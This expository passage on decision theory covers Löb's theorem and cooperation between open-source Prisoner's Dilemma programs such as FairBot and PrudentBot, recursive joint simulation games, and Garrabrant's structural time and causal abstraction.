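The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". PA can then reason as follows:

1. Gödel's methods allow us to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ is true".
2. Suppose that L is provable. Then "L is provable" is itself provable, because one can check the proof of L. Combining this with L gives a proof of φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable.
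3. By assumption, φ is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, φ is true. This statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and φ follows.

Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If φ is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. PA can prove from the two programs' code that if φ is provable, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

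The argument doesn't require the two programs to be copies. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use different axioms, within certain limits. A follower of causal decision theory could also choose FairBot. If Dorothea's opponent has submitted FairBot, she can get 3 by submitting a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate, and at most 2 with any other program. Her choice affects what FairBot does, because FairBot reads her program.

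FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. For this second proof, it adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs this axiom to cooperate with FairBot, which defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

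A real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that examine only proofs up to a certain length. They cooperate if the limit is high enough and defect if it is too low for any useful proof. Levine lists the required limit as an open problem, even for a single standard set of axioms. Without an answer, the theorem does not establish that two FairBots could cooperate in a practical amount of time.

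### Changing what happens when no proof turns up

Löb's theorem can lead programs to defect as well as to cooperate. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot seems more generous than FairBot. If there is a proof that both defect, each finds it and defects. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore such a proof, and both defect. Two FairBots cooperate by the same argument, because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation instead.

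*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) settles what happens when a FairBot (which it calls DupocBot) meets a RaifBot (CupodBot) with the same limit on proof length. The argument uses a symmetry between the programs. If we swap their names and also swap "cooperate" with "defect", a proof that RaifBot cooperates becomes an equally long proof that FairBot defects. So if FairBot found the first proof, RaifBot would find the second and defect, contradicting FairBot's proof. Since the axioms prove only true statements, neither program finds a proof. FairBot then defects and RaifBot cooperates, so RaifBot gets 0.

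Duclaux and colleagues also wrote out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Some of their results still depend on an open question about the length of proofs, and the Lean versions state this as a condition.

ContrarianBot, also from *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, defects if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays against a copy of itself, a proof that the copy cooperates would make both programs defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. No such proof exists, so both searches fail and both programs cooperate. ContrarianBot therefore cooperates with itself, but the axioms it uses cannot prove this.

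ContrarianBot fails to do the opposite of its counterpart because it acts only on what it can prove. An outsider with stronger axioms can predict it correctly, just as an outsider can predict a contrary chooser who never hears the forecast. In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) uses the term "interference" for cases where one cannot establish a fact independently of the attempt to represent it, and includes programs that receive a prediction of their output and reverse it. One of Ismael's examples is asking a computer whether it is about to answer "no".

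### Simulations inside simulations

The order of decisions is easier to define if the players watch simulations. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two agents who, before choosing, watch a simulation of both of them facing the same game. Both care only about the payoffs in the real game.

A single simulation does not help the agents cooperate. Only the real agents have a simulation to watch, so they can tell that they are real. Nobody will respond to their choices, so they defect. The simulated agents know that the real ones will defect whatever they see, so they gain nothing by cooperating either.

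Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The pair at the bottom chooses first, without seeing any other choices. Each pair above sees the choices made below it and then chooses, and the real pair chooses last. An agent who has watched 40 rounds of choices does not know whether it is real or in a simulation that another pair is watching as the forty-first round.

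They prove that this game is equivalent to playing the original game over and over, with later rounds counting for less. Let p be the probability that the device runs each further simulation. The real agents watch exactly k rounds of choices if the device runs k simulations and then refuses, which has probability

pᵏ(1 − p)

In a repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the one before, the round that follows k others has the same weight, once we scale the weights to add up to 1. Any pair of strategies therefore gives the same expected payoffs in both games. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, even though it starts last.

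Dorothea and Theodora can use a strategy called grim trigger, under which they cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated in the simulations they have seen, and defect otherwise. If both follow it, each gets 3. Suppose that Dorothea considers defecting after watching any number of cooperative rounds. Her credence in being real is 1 − p, and in that case she gets 5. If she is simulated, the pairs above her will see her defect and will defect too, so the real Dorothea gets 2. The expected payoff from defecting is

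5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p

This is less than 3 if p is above 2/3. If p is 0.99, it is only 2.03.

Unlike superrationality, this argument does not require taking a side in Newcomb's problem, because the simulated choice has ordinary effects on the agents who watch it. It also avoids most of the dispute about self-locating credences. When agents choose, they know how many rounds they have seen, so they never face exactly the same situation twice, and thirders and some kinds of halfer agree about what credences the agents should have.

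Because of the equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games also applies. If p is high enough, any average payoffs possible in the game can occur in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. For the twins, that minimum is 2. They might cooperate throughout, but Dorothea could also defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten and cooperate otherwise, while insisting that Theodora always cooperate and threatening to defect in every later round if she refuses. If p is close to 1, Dorothea would average about 3.2 and Theodora about 2.7. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. In some other games, the new equilibria can be worse for the players than those of the original game.

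Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to be beneficial in practice, since players would probably have to agree to use it and would agree only if they expected to gain. This is a good reason to expect players to do better with the device than without it. But the need for consent does not guarantee fairness, because Theodora gets more from the unfair arrangement than the 2 she would get from mutual defection.

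The chain must also have no known maximum length. If the device never runs more than 100 simulations, a pair that has seen 100 knows it is real and defects. Cooperation then unravels by backward induction, as in the take-or-leave game.

Agents must also be unable to tell simulations from reality. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs programs written by Alice and Bob to decide how much each will give to charity. The programs receive only a list of earlier donations, so they cannot tell which run is real. If the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems to simulate them.

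### A coarse choice before the detailed one

Recursive simulation has a clear order, from the deepest level to the real one, but the FairBots' decisions have no such order, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. *Saving Time* (2021), by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes removing such loops by letting a rough description of an event have a different place in time from a detailed description of the same event.

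In Newcomb's problem, the abstract fact that someone will take one box would come before the Predictor fills the boxes, and the detailed physical act would come afterwards. With the FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation would come first, followed by the steps each program executes. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, gives an example from chess in which a player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which influences the opponent's next move. This is a loop only if we treat the guessed move and the actual move as one event.

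Pearl's causal diagrams represent such cases badly. A coarse fact is a function of the detailed facts, as the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles. The natural arrow runs from the detailed facts to the coarse one, the opposite of the order Garrabrant wants. If we drew the arrow from coarse to detailed instead, we could still add a second copy of the coarse fact, calculated from the detailed ones, and the diagram would not show which copy should count as the real one.

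*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) describes a further, mathematical obstacle. Its example is the energies of the particles in a gas, their average, and a slightly inaccurate measurement of that average. Once we know the average, learning the individual energies doesn't help us predict the measurement. If we know the individual energies first, learning the average doesn't help either, because we can already calculate it. In a causal diagram, these two facts together would imply that the measurement is independent of both the energies and the average, which is false. So no causal diagram has exactly the right pattern of independence. The same pattern can hold among a detailed description of someone's choice, the option they choose, and a fallible forecast of that option.

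Garrabrant and colleagues replace the diagram with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors. The history of a fact is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One fact comes before another in "structural time" if its history is part of the other's history. With two coins, the result of the first coin comes before the total number of heads, because the total depends on both coins. Two facts are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The main theorem is that two facts are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every assignment of probabilities to the factors.

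We can apply this to a simple version of Newcomb's problem with three factors: the chooser's settled view about the boxes, whether the Predictor makes a mistake, and how the chooser's hand moves. Suppose the settled view determines whether the chooser takes one box or two.

| Fact | History |
|---|---|
| Whether the chooser takes one box or two | settled view |
| The forecast | settled view, mistake |
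| The choice and the hand movement | settled view, hand movement |
| The choice, the hand movement and what is in the box | all three |

As Garrabrant proposed, the coarse choice comes before the forecast, and the forecast comes before the full event in which the chooser opens the box. A coarse fact can never be later than a detailed description that includes it. The problem of the two copies also disappears, because facts that carry the same information have the same history. However, the choice and hand movement taken together are neither before nor after the forecast, because their joint history and the forecast's history each include a factor that the other lacks.

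A two-boxer can accept everything in this table. The choice comes before the forecast only because the settled view is a common cause of both and the forecast also depends on something else. Similarly, if the lesion alone determined whether Susan smoked, and the lesion and chance together determined whether she got cancer, her smoking would come before her cancer in structural time, even though smoking is harmless. Structural time describes what facts depend on, and we still need a decision theory to tell us which of those facts we should aim at when we choose.

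It is also unclear how to apply structural time to the FairBots. Two fixed programs involve no randomness, so every fact about what they do has an empty history, and the proof is no earlier than the cooperation. To put the proof first, we would have to treat the results of unfinished calculations as if they were random. Garrabrant and colleagues say only that their framework may help with systems that refer to themselves, and they call this speculative.

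Most later work instead uses causal abstraction, which gives each level of description its own causal model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) explains the main requirement, that the models should agree about the effects of interventions. Changing the particles and then calculating the new temperature should give the same result as making the corresponding change in the temperature model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) identifies conditions for recovering the coarse model from detailed data, apart from simple differences in how the model is written. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) measures how far a coarse model falls short of the requirement about interventions.

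With these methods, researchers can test whether a coarse description is good. But Garrabrant's proposal needs an order from a coarse fact to a forecast and then to a detailed fact, which separate models do not provide. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers keep the levels apart because a single causal diagram cannot contain both.

### Whether there is only one order

Nobody has given a definition of logical time that covers all these cases. Demski calls it an aid to intuition that should not be taken too seriously, and says it adds nothing formal to the idea that some logical facts depend on others. In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant admits we do not know where such an order would come from or how an agent could learn it.

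One objection is that the order depends on the method used to solve a problem. The facts about two FairBots must be consistent with each other, but someone can work them out starting with either program. Structural time and proof length also order facts differently, and proof length depends on the axioms and notation. This objection is weaker for recursive simulation, where the order of the calculations is a fact about what the device does.

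Even if each agent had a precise definition, they might not have the same one. Suppose Parfit's driver has caught a traveller lying. The traveller might want to show that they have since thought further and would now pay, but this would help only if the driver agreed about what counts as further thought. In chicken, if Peter and Mary use different axioms, each may have a short proof of their own choice and only a long proof of the other's. Each could then conclude that their own choice comes earlier and that the other will predict it and swerve, in which case both would go straight and crash.
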